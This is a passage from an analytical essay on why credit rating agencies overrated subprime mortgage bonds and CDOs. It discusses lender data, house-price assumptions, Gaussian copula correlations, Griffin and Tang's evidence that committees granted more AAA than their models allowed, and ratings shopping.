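Rajan and colleagues test this with data on securitized subprime loans from 1997 to 2006. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained only 3% of the variation in borrowers' interest rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders were relying much less on their own judgement. In the journal version of the paper, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) report that lenders came to set rates using only the information they reported to investors.

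The researchers then fitted a default model to loans made between 1997 and 2000, when lenders securitized fewer of them. It predicted too few defaults among loans made from 2001 onwards, and the error grew as securitization increased. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores, high loan-to-value ratios or little documentation, whom a lender most needs to investigate in person. As a check, the researchers fitted a model to loans from part of the early period and used it to predict defaults on low-documentation loans made in 1999 and 2000. Its errors averaged close to zero.

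Falling house prices could explain some of the later errors. When Rajan and colleagues refitted the model on more recent loans and allowed for price changes in each state, about half of the error remained. Prices might still explain that half, because a statewide average can miss local crashes, and defaults rise steeply once borrowers owe more than their houses are worth. Gerardi and colleagues wrote in 2008 that nobody had managed to separate the effect of a hidden decline in lending standards from that of a mistaken estimate of how prices affect foreclosures. Falling prices are a less likely explanation for the errors on loans made between 2001 and 2004, since the model was already predicting too few defaults while prices rose.

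An agency with no commercial stake could easily have missed this problem at first. It would have been less likely to miss it for several years, because anyone who compared the forecasts with the results could have seen them diverge. In November 2007, four months after the first mass downgrades, S&P raised its predicted defaults on loans with no documentation by about 60%.

### False loan data

Some of the loan data were also false. Griffin reports that Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015) compared the loan details given to investors with independent sources and found misreporting at every major underwriter. Griffin and Maturana (2016) estimated that 48.8% of loans had at least one of three kinds of misreporting. That estimate excludes false statements about income and savings, so the full share was probably higher.

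Undisclosed second mortgages could make a loss forecast much too low. Suppose half the borrowers in a pool have an undisclosed second mortgage worth 20% of the house's value. The pool's average leverage is then ten percentage points higher than reported. In Moody's hypothetical pool, ten extra points of first-mortgage debt raised the expected loss by about 60%. If second mortgages had a similar effect, the expected loss would have been about 60% higher than the analyst forecast.

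Underwriters often knew about the problems. They paid outside firms to check samples of loans, and in settlements with the US Department of Justice, 11 banks acknowledged that deficiencies were widely known inside their companies. Griffin adds that the prices of mortgage bonds did not reflect the misreporting, so buyers were apparently unaware of it. His evidence does not establish that rating analysts saw the results of the loan checks.

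False data also excuse less of the size of the forecasting errors than they seem to. Bank B made its forecast before the misreporting came to light, yet the losses it predicted for a meltdown were close to those that markets later expected. An agency could have estimated the main risk roughly correctly from the reported data if it had taken the possibility of a fall in house prices seriously.

But the misreporting may have made that price fall worse. Griffin cites evidence that house prices fell by 32.5% in postcodes with a lot of misreporting and by only 5.4% in those with little. He attributes this to dishonest lenders giving credit to people who could not afford it, which pushed prices up before they crashed. He acknowledges that most of the research cannot firmly establish cause and effect. If he is right, an analyst who trusted the loan data would have misjudged future house prices as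 well as the borrowers.

### How much weight a national crash deserved

Bank A's analysts gave the standard case for optimism in December 2005. They called the risk of a national decline in house prices "remote" because US prices had not fallen over a full year since at least 1972. They knew prices had crashed in particular regions, but each crash had come with a deep regional recession, and few economists expected a national one. The argument was reasonable but turned out to be wrong. National prices had fallen about 15% by the beginning of 2008, when the recession had barely started.

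The record since 1972 was also much weaker evidence than it seemed. Even if the chance of a national fall had been 9% every year, there would have been about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 33 years. House prices tend to keep moving in the same direction for years at a time, so 33 years contain far fewer than 33 independent tests. Inflation was part of the reason the record showed no national fall. Analysts at another bank pointed out in November 2005 that inflation-adjusted prices had often fallen.

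Forecasters had plenty of examples of falling house prices to draw on. US house prices fell nationally in the Great Depression. In the early 1990s they fell in Britain, Sweden and Finland, and in Japan they began a decline that lasted more than a decade. Massachusetts had about 9,300 foreclosures in 1992, at the worst point of its own housing bust. A forecaster might have argued that modern America was different from all of these places, but could not have said that a severe fall was unimaginable. S&P had even tested the effects of a severe fall, which it described as "highly unlikely".

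Many people seem to have sincerely believed that a large fall in house prices was unlikely. Gerardi and colleagues describe a lively debate in 2005 over whether houses were overvalued, and think an informed person could genuinely have concluded that prices would not fall much. One bank's analysts kept finding signs of stability even after prices had begun to fall. In their monthly updates, they reported "Tentative stabilization" in February 2007 and "Near the bottom" in September, but their November headline began with "UGLY!"

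A sincere belief that a crash was unlikely is enough to explain why an analyst would recommend mortgage bonds. But a AAA rating on a CDO implied a chance of default of 1 in 10,000 or less, and a few decades without a national fall in house prices were too little evidence to justify that estimate.

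## The default-correlation assumption and the safety of senior tranches

A CDO's rating depended on an assumption about how likely the bonds in its pool were to fail together. The agencies came to rely on a model called the Gaussian copula to turn that assumption into a rating. Felix Salmon blamed the model for much of the financial crisis in a February 2009 *Wired* article, "The Formula That Killed Wall Street".

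### How the model works

Every borrower in the model has a hidden score, which can stand for the value of a company's assets. Wojtowicz (2012), in *CDOs and the Financial Crisis*, writes the score of borrower i as

V_i = √ρ × Y + √(1 − ρ) × X_i

Y is a shared factor, such as the state of the economy, and is the same for everyone. X_i is a private factor, such as a lost job or a failed product. Both are independent draws from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The asset correlation, ρ, sets how much the shared factor matters. The square roots keep the standard deviation of each score at one and make the correlation between any two scores equal to ρ.

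A borrower defaults if their score falls below a threshold. Let N(z) be the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below z, and let N⁻¹ be its inverse. If each borrower defaults with probability p, the threshold is N⁻¹(p), which is −1.28 when p is 10%. Changing ρ only changes how much defaults cluster, not how likely any one borrower is to default.

Now suppose the shared factor takes a particular value, y. Only private luck remains, so defaults are independent, and each borrower defaults with probability

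p(y) = N( (N⁻¹(p) − √ρ × y) / √(1 − ρ) )

In a very large pool, borrowers' individual luck averages out, so almost exactly this share of them defaults. If p is 10% and ρ is 20%, then 7.6% of the pool defaults when the economy is average (y = 0), and 33% defaults when it is two standard deviations worse. If ρ is only 5%, 20% of the pool defaults in the same bad economy.

The share of the pool that defaults, L, exceeds some level x only if y is low enough. The probability of that is

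P(L > x) = N( (N⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × N⁻¹(x)) / √ρ )

### A tranche that can survive 30% defaults

Suppose a large pool of loans has a default probability of 10%, and a tranche takes losses only if more than 30% of the loans default. With an asset correlation of 20%, the formula gives the probability that the tranche takes losses as N((−1.282 + 0.894 × 0.524) / 0.447) = N(−1.82) = 3.5%. The table repeats the calculation for other asset correlations. It also shows the default correlation, which is the correlation between the default events themselves and is much smaller than the asset correlation.

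| Asset correlation | Default correlation | Chance that the tranche takes losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.018 | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.037 | 0.7% |
| 20% | 0.080 | 3.5% |
| 30% | 0.129 | 6.2% |

Raising the asset correlation from 5% to 20% makes the tranche about 120 times riskier, although the pool's average default rate is the same in every row. Errors in the default probability matter too. If the correlation stays at 5% but the default probability is 15% instead of 10%, the chance of a loss rises from 0.03% to 0.9%.

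The formula also shows that, at an asset correlation of 20%, this senior tranche takes losses only in the worst 3.5% of economic scenarios, whereas a corporate bond with the same default probability might fail in a good year because of a bad manager. Coval and colleagues compare senior tranches to catastrophe bonds for the whole economy, and argue that investors should have demanded much higher yields on them than on corporate bonds with the same rating. Wojtowicz adds that even if the ratings had been perfectly accurate, CDO tranches would have been prone to large downgrades in a recession.

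### Who developed it and who used it

MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, trace the large-pool formula to Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist who derived it between 1987 and 1991. He had worked on a scheme to let banks swap loans, but the banks never took it up. His derivation circulated privately, and J.P. Morgan drew on his work for CreditMetrics, a system for measuring credit risk that it released in 1997. These models covered a single period. They could estimate whether a company would default within five years, for example, but not when.

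David X. Li, who had trained in actuarial science and statistics, removed that limit in papers published in 1999 and 2000. He borrowed a method from actuaries who priced annuities for married couples. The death of one spouse can raise the other's risk of dying, and the actuaries had modelled this with a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one. Li treated a company's default like a death. His 2000 paper gave banks a way to model the timing of many related defaults, and the earlier models turned out to be Gaussian copulas too.

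The rating agencies mostly used simpler copula models than Li's. MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, uses technical documents and interviews to date their adoption. S&P introduced a copula model for CDOs in November 2001, Fitch in July 2003 and Moody's in May 2004. Moody's switched only partially, because it was attached to an older method that replaced a pool of related debts with a smaller number of independent ones. S&P did not model the timing of defaults in Li's way until December 2005, and Fitch kept running a one-period model year by year.

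None of the three rating agencies used a copula to rate RMBS. For a AAA rating, S&P required a mortgage bond to survive default rates based on the Great Depression, adjusted for the riskiness of the loans. Moody's used a lognormal loss distribution for subprime pools. The copula therefore cannot explain mistakes in the RMBS ratings themselves.

### Where the correlation of 0.3 came from

Nobody can observe an asset correlation directly. For companies, banks often used the correlation between share prices as a substitute. S&P tried to estimate it from past defaults but had too few cases. It chose 0.3 for companies in the same industry, partly because that gave results similar to those of its previous rules. Under those rules, analysts marked down debts from any industry that made up too much of the pool.

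Correlation was harder to estimate for mortgage bonds. They had no share prices, very few had defaulted, and until February 2007 there was no market index from which to infer traders' estimates of the correlation. S&P again chose 0.3 for bonds backed by the same type of loan, partly for consistency with the corporate figure, according to one of MacKenzie's interviewees. Moody's started from 0.22, based on how its own ratings had moved together, and added 0.1 if the bonds came from the same year. Fitch used up to 0.55, but because its model restarted each year, this may have been no stricter in practice than S&P's 0.3.

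The effect of a 0.3 correlation on a CDO depends on the default probabilities used with it. In June 2006 S&P assumed that a BBB mortgage bond had a 0.488% chance of defaulting within three years. If one such bond defaults, the chance that another will default rises to only about 4% with a correlation of 0.3, but to about a third with a correlation of 0.8.

MacKenzie argues that a correlation of 0.3 looked cautious when S&P chose it. Subprime bonds then made up only 30% to 40% of a typical ABS CDO, and S&P assumed a correlation of 0.1 between different types of loan, compared with zero between different industries. A 2004 S&P study found a correlation of 0.06 between losses on pairs of mortgage pools from 1995 to 2002. Critics attacked the assumption of zero correlation between industries, but MacKenzie found nobody who clearly objected to the 0.3.

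This is good evidence that the original choice was honest, but weaker evidence about what followed. The study covered years of rising house prices, so a shared national shock could not appear in its data. As subprime bonds came to dominate ABS CDOs, the assumption about their correlation with one another became the most important one. A rater with no commercial stake would have had good reason to re-examine it.

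### Two teams and the same diversification counted twice

The agencies had separate teams for mortgage bonds and CDOs. When ABS CDOs appeared, the CDO teams took the mortgage teams' ratings as given and treated the bonds much like corporate debt. This was convenient because they already used the corporate bond department's ratings to rate corporate CDOs and could keep their existing software.

The analogy was misleading because much of the risk in a company's bond is specific to that company, and pooling can reduce it. A mortgage bond already pools thousands of loans from across the country, which removes most of the risk specific to individual loans. The mortgage team gave credit for this diversification when it rated the bonds, and the CDO team did so again when it rated CDOs made from those bonds.

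Suppose many large pools are like the one in the earlier example, with a default probability of 10% and an asset correlation of 20%, and all depend on the same national economy. Each pool has a tranche that takes losses if defaults pass 30%, which has a 3.5% chance of happening. Every pool passes 30% at the same value of Y, so all the tranches take losses together, and combining them in a CDO gives no protection, however many the CDO buys. Real pools differed from one another, so the true correlation between their tranches was below 1, but it could still be far above 0.3.

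Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency tried to estimate the default correlation between BBB bonds. They applied Vasicek's model to the mortgages themselves, spread the resulting losses across deals, and counted how often pairs of bonds failed together. They got a correlation of around 0.8. One of them told MacKenzie that they never wrote up the work because they considered the method simplistic and were not responsible for ABS CDOs at the time.

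The agencies did look through to the underlying debts when they rated CDO-squareds, which MacKenzie describes as CDOs made of tranches of corporate CDOs. One team was responsible for both layers. It merged the companies from all the underlying CDOs and ran the copula on the combined pool, so it counted diversification only once. Because issuers paid for both kinds of rating, MacKenzie takes this contrast as evidence that the division of labour mattered, not only the pursuit of fees.

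There were also practical reasons not to analyse ABS CDOs this way. An agency would have had to merge loan data from many deals and work out how the payments flowed through each one. Some ABS CDOs held pieces of other ABS CDOs, which slowed the calculations, and a manager could change the collateral at any time. MacKenzie's interviewees still regarded a full analysis as not quite practical. But the specialists' rough version suggests that an agency could at least have found that a correlation of 0.3 was much too low.

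MacKenzie found no clear evidence that the agencies saw the danger and ignored it for the sake of fees. He explains persuasively why they began with the two-step method, but his account relies partly on people recalling their own conduct after a disaster, and the figure of 0.8 comes from an unpublished exercise. Routine also does not fully explain why an agency left the result unexamined in a year when issuers sold more than $300 billion of ABS CDOs. An analyst might have dropped it because of the extra work, which would be honest error, or because a higher correlation would have ended a profitable business. One interviewee told MacKenzie that a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs built from BBB mortgage bonds unviable.

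### How a second layer magnifies errors

Even without double counting, a CDO made from tranches is unusually sensitive to mistakes. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 CDOs, each holding 100 bonds with a 5% chance of default over five years. Investors recovered half their money on any bond that defaulted. Each CDO had a junior tranche that absorbed the first 6% of losses, a middle tranche that absorbed the next 6%, and a senior tranche above them. The researchers then pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided that pool the same way. They rated every tranche by its chance of default and repeated the exercise with riskier bonds.

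| Tranche | Bonds have a 5% default probability | 7.5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, senior | AAA | AAA | A+ |
| First layer, middle | BBB− | B+ | CCC |
| Second layer, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Second layer, middle | AAA | BBB− | Below the rating scale |

If an analyst estimated the default probability at 5% when it was really 7.5%, the bonds would deserve BB− instead of BB+, a fairly small error. The same mistake would drop the second layer's middle tranche from AAA to the edge of junk. If the true probability were 10%, that tranche would lose half of its expected payoff, while the first layer's senior tranche would lose only 0.01%. At 12.5%, even the second layer's senior tranche would drop to B−.

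A modest rise in bond defaults greatly increases the chance that a thin tranche fails. That higher chance becomes the default probability of the assets in the next layer of securities, which magnifies the increase again.

Errors in correlation had a similar effect. When Coval and colleagues raised their correlation setting from 20% to 40%, the second layer's middle tranche fell from AAA to B+. (Their setting appears to be the weight on the shared factor, √ρ. Their results at 20% match an asset correlation of about 4%, so the change to 40% corresponds to a rise from roughly 4% to 16%.)

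The simulation treated defaults in different CDOs as independent. But mortgage deals all depended on the same national housing market, so a real second layer, such as an ABS CDO, would have been more fragile than the simulated one.

### Why uncertainty should have lowered the ratings

An analyst who is unsure of a model's inputs and reasonably uses the best estimate of each one will underestimate the risk of a senior tranche, even if the estimates are right on average.

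In the earlier pool, with a 10% default probability and an asset correlation of 5%, the tranche has a 0.03% chance of taking losses. If the analyst thinks the true default probability is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the best estimate is still 10%, but the tranche is riskier. Its chance of losses is almost zero at 5% and 0.94% at 15%, which averages to 0.47%, about 16 times the risk at the best estimate. The lower default probability cannot offset the higher one because the risk at 10% was already close to zero and could hardly fall further.

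Uncertainty about the default probability also acts like extra correlation, because an error in the analyst's estimate affects every loan at once. In this example, allowing for that uncertainty raises the default correlation from 0.018 to about 0.046.

Coval and colleagues recommend a Bayesian approach, in which the rater assigns probabilities to the possible values of each input and averages the risk over all of them. This was especially important for subprime mortgages, because the agencies had so little history to learn from. It would also have produced far fewer AAA securities. An agency paid by issuers had little incentive to make that change, but Coval and colleagues note that bank regulators and many investors also failed to appreciate how fragile the estimates were. That others made the same mistake makes honest error more plausible, though many of them relied on the agencies' judgement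 instead of forming their own.

### Low correlations on corporate loans

The agencies also assumed low correlations for collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which are CDOs backed by loans to companies. Nickerson and Griffin (2017), in *Debt correlations in the wake of the financial crisis*, report that the agencies' assumptions implied a default correlation of only 0.01 before the crisis and 0.03 afterwards. They estimate a correlation of 0.12 after accounting for observable risk factors and "frailty", a hidden influence that makes many borrowers riskier at the same time. They calculate that this gap led the agencies to understate the credit risk of CLOs by 26%.

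A tranche near the top of a deal can be much more sensitive to correlation than that. In the example pool, the tranche's chance of taking losses would be about 0.0003% at a default correlation of 0.01, 0.3% at 0.03, and 5.8% at 0.12. These figures illustrate the effect of correlation and are not estimates for real CLOs, which had different loans and structures.

Nickerson and Griffin's correlations cannot show how wrong 0.3 was for mortgage bonds, because they measure default correlation between companies, whereas 0.3 was an asset correlation. CDOs of corporate debt relied on the same kind of model and on correlations that now look too low, yet they did not collapse as ABS CDOs did. MacKenzie suggests this was partly because cheap credit financed buyouts of larger and safer companies, which offset looser terms on the loans. A low correlation assumption therefore left senior tranches exposed,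 but it took very heavy defaults to ruin them.

### The formula or its inputs

There is a real case against the formula. For any asset correlation below 100%, the Gaussian copula predicts that extreme events cluster less and less as they become rarer, which makes it a poor model of AAA tranches, since they fail only in extreme events. The standard version also uses the same correlation in good times and bad, although the analyst Mark Adelson had argued as early as 2003 that correlation can rise in a downturn. Reducing the risk to a single number also made it easy to apply the 0.3 used for companies to mortgage bonds.

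But the same formula shows the danger when the inputs change. The example here is a CDO that holds many BBB mortgage bonds and has 25% protection beneath its AAA tranche, assuming that a bond that defaults loses everything. The table gives the chance that the AAA tranche takes losses within three years. The first row uses S&P's default probability of 0.488%. The second uses 5%, roughly the chance of a BBB wipeout implied by Bank B's forecast in August 2005.

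| Default probability of each BBB bond | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.488% | 0.011% | 0.14% | 0.54% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 4.9% | 6.7% |

S&P assumed a three-year default probability of 0.008% for AAA mortgage bonds and 0.014% for AA+. With S&P's inputs, the CDO tranche would come very close to AAA. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it to BBB+, which supports the interviewee's claim that the business could not have survived that higher figure. At a correlation of 0.8, the tranche would be rated BBB−, slightly worse than the bonds it was made from.

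The assumed default probability mattered even more. Raising it from 0.488% to 5%, with the correlation still at 0.3, gives the tranche a 2.4% chance of loss, which corresponds to a rating well into junk. According to figures MacKenzie cites, 56% of the BBB subprime bonds issued from 2005 to 2007 had defaulted by July 2009. With that many defaults, a CDO made up of these bonds would have failed at any plausible correlation.

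Both inputs failed for the same reason, however. If there is a 5% chance of a national crash that wipes out nearly every BBB bond, then each bond has at least a 5% chance of default, and the bonds will mostly default together. An analyst who leaves out the crash will underestimate both the default probability and the correlation. A different copula would not have fixed this. The specialists who found a correlation of 0.8 used the oldest and simplest version of the same formula.

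## Ratings compared with the models behind them

However good an agency's model was, its rating committee could rate more of a CDO AAA than the model supported. Griffin and Tang looked for such departures in data from one of the three large agencies on 916 CDOs issued between January 1997 and December 2007, including 393 CLOs and 373 ABS CDOs. The detailed figures here come from their 2009 draft. The version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012 has the same sample and the same main pattern. In the draft's abstract, Griffin and Tang put the average gap between model and rating at 12.1%. In the published abstract, they instead described upward adjustments as frequent and increasingly large, so the pattern is more secure than the draft's exact averages.

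### From the model to a AAA tranche

The agency's analysts ran a copula model on the collateral to find its scenario default rate, which the pool should exceed no more often than a AAA bond defaults. S&P's published standard for a seven-year AAA tranche was a 0.285% chance of default. The underwriter separately simulated the deal's cash flows under many combinations of interest rates, recoveries and default timing to find the break-even default rate, the highest rate at which the tranche would still be paid in full. A tranche could get a AAA rating if its break-even rate was above the scenario rate.

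Griffin and Tang calculate the AAA share that the model allowed by subtracting the scenario rate from 100%. They define the "adjustment" as the difference between that share and the share granted.

For Independence III, the CDO that could not issue its top notes without two AAA ratings, S&P reported a scenario rate of 21.11%, so the model allowed 78.89% of the deal to be AAA. The deal issued $248 million of AAA notes out of $300 million, or 82.67%, so the adjustment was 3.78 percentage points. Across the sample, the scenario rates for AAA and BBB, which are eight notches apart, differed by 14.4 points on average. By simple proportion, 3.78 points is about two notches, so without the adjustment the notes would have earned roughly AA.

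Griffin and Tang built their own copula simulation to find out whether the agency's model was unusual. They used the agency's average inputs for each pool and assumed that holders recovered 40% of any defaulted asset. The simulation allowed an average AAA share of 58%, compared with 63% for the agency's model, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.82. The agency's model was therefore fairly conventional. Because the simulation relied on the agency's inputs, it could not show whether those inputs were right.

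### The share that the agency granted

The agency granted more AAA than its model allowed in 84% of the deals. The adjustments were largest where the model allowed least.

| CDOs | AAA share the model allowed | Adjustment | AAA share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 916 | 63.4% | 12.1 points | 75.5% |
| Fifth with the lowest model share | 42.6% | 26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Fifth with the highest model share | about 85% | about zero | 85.3% |

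The correlation between the allowed and granted shares was only 0.49, so the model's output accounts for about a quarter of the variation in what the agency granted. The average adjustment for ABS CDOs also grew during the boom, from 0.3 points in 2003 and 2004 to 5.7 in 2005, 10.1 in 2006 and 15.3 in 2007.

For CLOs issued from April 2007, the agency's average correlation assumption was 0.54, up from 0.29 for earlier deals, and the AAA share its model allowed fell from 58.1% to 49.8%. The AAA share the agency granted was 72.6% in both periods. Some of the later deals may have been designed under the older assumptions, but a stricter model would normally shrink the AAA tranche at least a little.

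Griffin and Tang then used their simulation to re-rate each AAA tranche at its actual size, and the average rating was BBB. They estimate that the lower ratings would have reduced the tranches' value by 20.1%, or $86 billion across the sample. The simulation was somewhat stricter than the agency's model, which might exaggerate the fall, but the agency's own scenario rates lead to a similar result. The average adjustment of 12.1 points and the 2.7 points from a separate discrepancy in the AAA standard together slightly exceed the 14.4 points between AAA and BBB.

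### Explanations other than favouritism

Fitch wrote in 2006 that its ratings came from a committee process and were "not simply model output". The agencies' committees could consider the manager's record, insurance, legal documents, hedges and access to emergency cash, none of which the collateral model covered.

Griffin and Tang tested whether the features they could measure explained the adjustments. The manager's experience, measured by the number of past deals, explained almost none of the variation. Insured deals received adjustments about four points larger, but only 6% of the CDOs had insurance. Emergency credit lines made no clear difference. Deals with more collateral relative to their debts received smaller adjustments, although a committee rewarding extra protection would have given them larger ones. They acknowledge that some feature they did not measure could still explain the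 pattern.

The cash-flow analysis is a more plausible explanation for positive adjustments. The AAA notes of Independence III had 17.33% protection beneath them, less than the scenario rate of 21.11%. But features such as surplus interest added about 5.4 points of protection, which raised the notes' break-even rate to 22.72%. The deal therefore passed S&P's full test despite its positive adjustment.

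Griffin and Tang reasoned that if cash-flow features justified the adjustments, deals with larger adjustments should have had break-even rates further above their scenario rates. Among 408 deals with the necessary data, they found the reverse. This result does not rule out the cash-flow explanation, because the margin by which a deal passes equals the protection added by cash-flow features minus the adjustment. For Independence III, that is 5.39 − 3.78 = 1.61 points. A larger adjustment reduces the margin, so the two would tend to move in opposite directions even if every adjustment were justified.

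Recoveries could matter too. The draft uses "default" and "loss" interchangeably, but if the agency's scenario rate counted defaults before recoveries, subtracting that rate from 100% understates the AAA share the model allowed. With a 40% recovery rate, the average scenario rate of 36.6% would mean a 22% loss and permit a 78% AAA share, more than the agency granted. Griffin and Tang's simulation is evidence against this interpretation, since it included 40% recoveries and still allowed only 58%. Even if the interpretation is right, the permitted AAA share for CLOs should have fallen by about five percentage points in 2007, when the granted share did not change.

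The draft also takes its scenario rates from the agency's first monitoring report on each deal. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, found that the monitoring department used stricter assumptions than the department that issued ratings. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from this difference in assumptions, and the committee may have stayed closer to its own department's results than the figures suggest.

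A cash-flow explanation would not remove the conflict of interest, because the underwriter ran the cash-flow simulations. S&P also loosened this part of its test in June 2006. A AAA tranche previously had to survive the worst cash-flow scenario, but S&P began setting the break-even rate at the fifth percentile of the scenarios. With 64 scenarios, that would disregard about the three worst. S&P may have decided on the merits that the old rule was too harsh, or the conflict of interest may have influenced its choice.

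The agencies' direct responses were brief. Griffin and Tang did not name the agency they studied. Tempkin (2011), in *Raters ignored internal feedback during CDO frenzy*, reported on their companion paper about the two departments and noted that only S&P used the term "scenario default rate". S&P had no comment. A Moody's spokesman replied that the method described did not appear to be Moody's. (Tempkin had been communications manager for S&P's structured finance group until the end of 2009.)

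The data record the size of each adjustment but not the reason for it. The AAA share stayed steady whatever the collateral, which suggests that the parties were working towards a customary deal size. Issuers wanted large AAA tranches because those were the cheapest to fund, and *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) links upward adjustments to competitors' more lenient assumptions. But a committee might also have honestly distrusted an unusually low model result and moved its rating back towards the norm.

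### What later downgrades add

Deals with larger adjustments did worse later, which should not have happened if the committees had seen real strengths that the model missed. Griffin and Tang compared the adjustments made when the deals were issued with downgrades up to July 2009, controlling for the type of CDO, its year and the features described above. An extra ten points of adjustment was associated with about 21% higher odds of a deeper downgrade. In a simpler version of the test, the same increase was associated with an extra half a notch of downgrade. The link held for both CLOs and other CDOs.

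This is evidence that the committees' judgement was poor, but it does not show why. The largest adjustments went to the pools with the highest scenario rates, and the comparison does not control for those rates, so riskier pools may have done worse just as the model predicted. In that case the committees overrode a useful warning, perhaps to please an issuer or perhaps because they sincerely thought the model overstated the risk.

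Rating agencies also issued the downgrades, and they may have relied more heavily on their models after the crisis began. An analyst applying the model strictly would have first downgraded the AAA notes with the least protection relative to their scenario rate, which are by definition the notes with the largest adjustments. This could explain some of the link between adjustments and downgrades, even if those notes lost no more principal than others.

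### AAA ratings that met only the AA standard

Griffin and Tang found another discrepancy within the model. To calculate a AAA scenario rate, the agency had to set the highest default probability a AAA tranche could have, and it published a limit for each maturity. For CDOs issued before April 2007, the limit it actually used met the published AAA standard in only 1.3% of cases. In 92.5% of cases (91.2% and 92.4% elsewhere in the draft), it met the AA standard, two notches lower. From April 2007, 91% of new deals met the AAA standard.

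The looser standard increased the average AAA share by 2.7 percentage points, much less than the adjustments did. But it did so by shrinking the part of the deal that was hardest to sell. Griffin and Tang calculate that without the looser standard, underwriters would have had to sell 12.05% of the average CDO rated BBB or lower, or unrated, instead of 9.35%.

Several details suggest that this began as a mistake. The agency applied the same looser figures to almost every CDO, whoever the issuer was, and they rose smoothly with maturity, as if somebody had loaded a different table of default rates. For the lowest grades, the figures were stricter than the published ones, which is hard to explain as a favour to issuers, although ratings of BBB or below made up only 5% of rated issuance by value. There are other signs of carelessness. Twenty-seven CDOs with very different collateral had identical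 scenario rates at all 19 grades from AAA to CCC−, and one monitoring analyst was responsible for 26 of them.

The agency's later conduct looks more deliberate. Its documents had included the published standard since at least 2002, so the error, if it was one, lasted for years and favoured issuers on the tranches that held most of the money. When the agency began to follow its published standard for new deals, it kept the looser one for existing deals until at least September 2008, when the data end. Griffin and Tang searched the agency's publications and found no announcement of a change. Applying the stricter standard to old deals could have forced many downgrades, just as subprime lenders were failing and a senior senator was calling on the agencies to testify.

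An agency might also have had an innocent reason to monitor each deal with the version of the model it used at issue, which was to avoid changing ratings merely because its software had changed. But someone at the agency presumably knew by then that new and old AAA ratings met different standards, and investors who compared them had no way to tell. The agency's failure to disclose the difference is harder to explain as an honest error than the original figures are. It could have kept quiet for fear of losing business, but fear of embarrassment or lawsuits would also have been enough to explain its silence.

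### Falling standards for mortgage bonds

Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010) ran a similar test on RMBS in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*. They studied 3,144 subprime and Alt-A deals issued from 2001 to 2007, nearly 90% of the market, using data on about 60,000 securities and 12.1 million loans.

Griffin and Tang had the agency's own model output, but Ashcraft and colleagues had to build a benchmark. They used a simple default model to predict each pool's risk from facts known at issue, such as credit scores and leverage. They then estimated how the protection beneath each grade varied with that risk and with other safeguards, such as bond insurance. If a later deal had less protection beneath its AAA bonds than an equally risky earlier deal with the same safeguards, the agencies had loosened their standards.

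By this measure, standards tightened from 2001 to 2004 and then loosened from the start of 2005 to mid-2007. (Griffin cites the paper as showing that RMBS ratings became increasingly optimistic from 2003, which dates the loosening too early.) The loosening isn't visible in the raw figures, because average protection in subprime deals stayed about level after 2004. It should have risen, because the pools were becoming riskier.

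Michael Kanef, who ran Moody's structured finance group, defended the firm's record in 2007 by testifying that its loss expectations and required protection on subprime pools had risen by about 30% between 2003 and 2006. His claim is compatible with the findings of Ashcraft and colleagues if the risk of the pools rose faster than the protection did.

The ratings contained useful information, since pools with more protection beneath their top bonds generally had worse loans. But deals with many low-documentation loans, which were made without proof of income, did worse than their ratings implied, even compared with other risky deals. This held for deals issued in every year from 2001 to 2007 and was visible in data available before the crisis, so the crash cannot be the whole explanation. Low-documentation loans gave the agencies more room for generous assumptions, but Rajan and colleagues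 found that default models also made especially large errors on these loans.

Ashcraft and colleagues note that standards fell when issuance was at its peak. Theories of conflicted rating agencies predict this, because fees at such times are large relative to the cost of a damaged reputation. But the researchers do not regard their results as conclusive about incentives. Confidence in house prices was also high in 2005, and an agency that honestly shared it would have seen less need for extra protection. Because the researchers measured standards against their own benchmark, a decline could mean that committees were lenient, that the agencies' models did not capture the growing risk, or both.

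A follow-up by Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2011), *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market*, gives some reason to doubt the committees' judgement. It isolated the differences in ratings that data on the loans and securities could not explain. These differences strongly influenced prices but were much weaker predictors of defaults. If they had reflected private knowledge about the deals, they should have predicted defaults well. The results were preliminary, however, and random errors by honest analysts would have produced much the same pattern.

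### If the agency had followed its model

The adjustments explain little about which types of CDO collapsed. They averaged 16.0 points for CLOs and 8.1 for ABS CDOs. Yet by July 2009, 30% of the AAA ratings on CLOs had fallen, compared with 78.6% of those on ABS CDOs.

Following the model would not have protected the buyers of ABS CDOs either. On average, 71.7% of an ABS CDO qualified for AAA under the model, but the agency rated 79.8% AAA. Following the model would have raised the share of the deal that took losses before the AAA notes from 20.2% to 28.3%. Cordell and colleagues estimated that ABS CDOs lost 65% of their value overall. In an average deal with a loss of that size, AAA holders would have lost 56% with the actual 20.2% share beneath them and 51% with the 28.3% share.

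## Competition for issuers and the choice among ratings

Competition is one possible reason an agency would rate more debt AAA than its own model allowed. Ratings shopping, in which the issuer buys the most favourable opinion, can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. In ratings catering, an agency loosens its own assessment to win business or match a competitor.

### How honest opinions become inflated ratings

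Suppose two agencies estimate how much of a pool deserves AAA. Their errors are independent, follow a bell curve, average zero and have a standard deviation of s. If the estimates are A and B, the higher one equals their average plus half the distance between them:

max(A, B) = (A + B)/2 + |A − B|/2

The first term is right on average, so all the bias comes from the second. The difference A − B has a standard deviation of √2 × s. A bell-curve variable centred on zero has an average absolute value of about 0.80 (exactly √(2/π)) times its standard deviation. The expected distance between the estimates is therefore 2s/√π, or about 1.13s, and the higher estimate is too high by half of that on average, about 0.56s.

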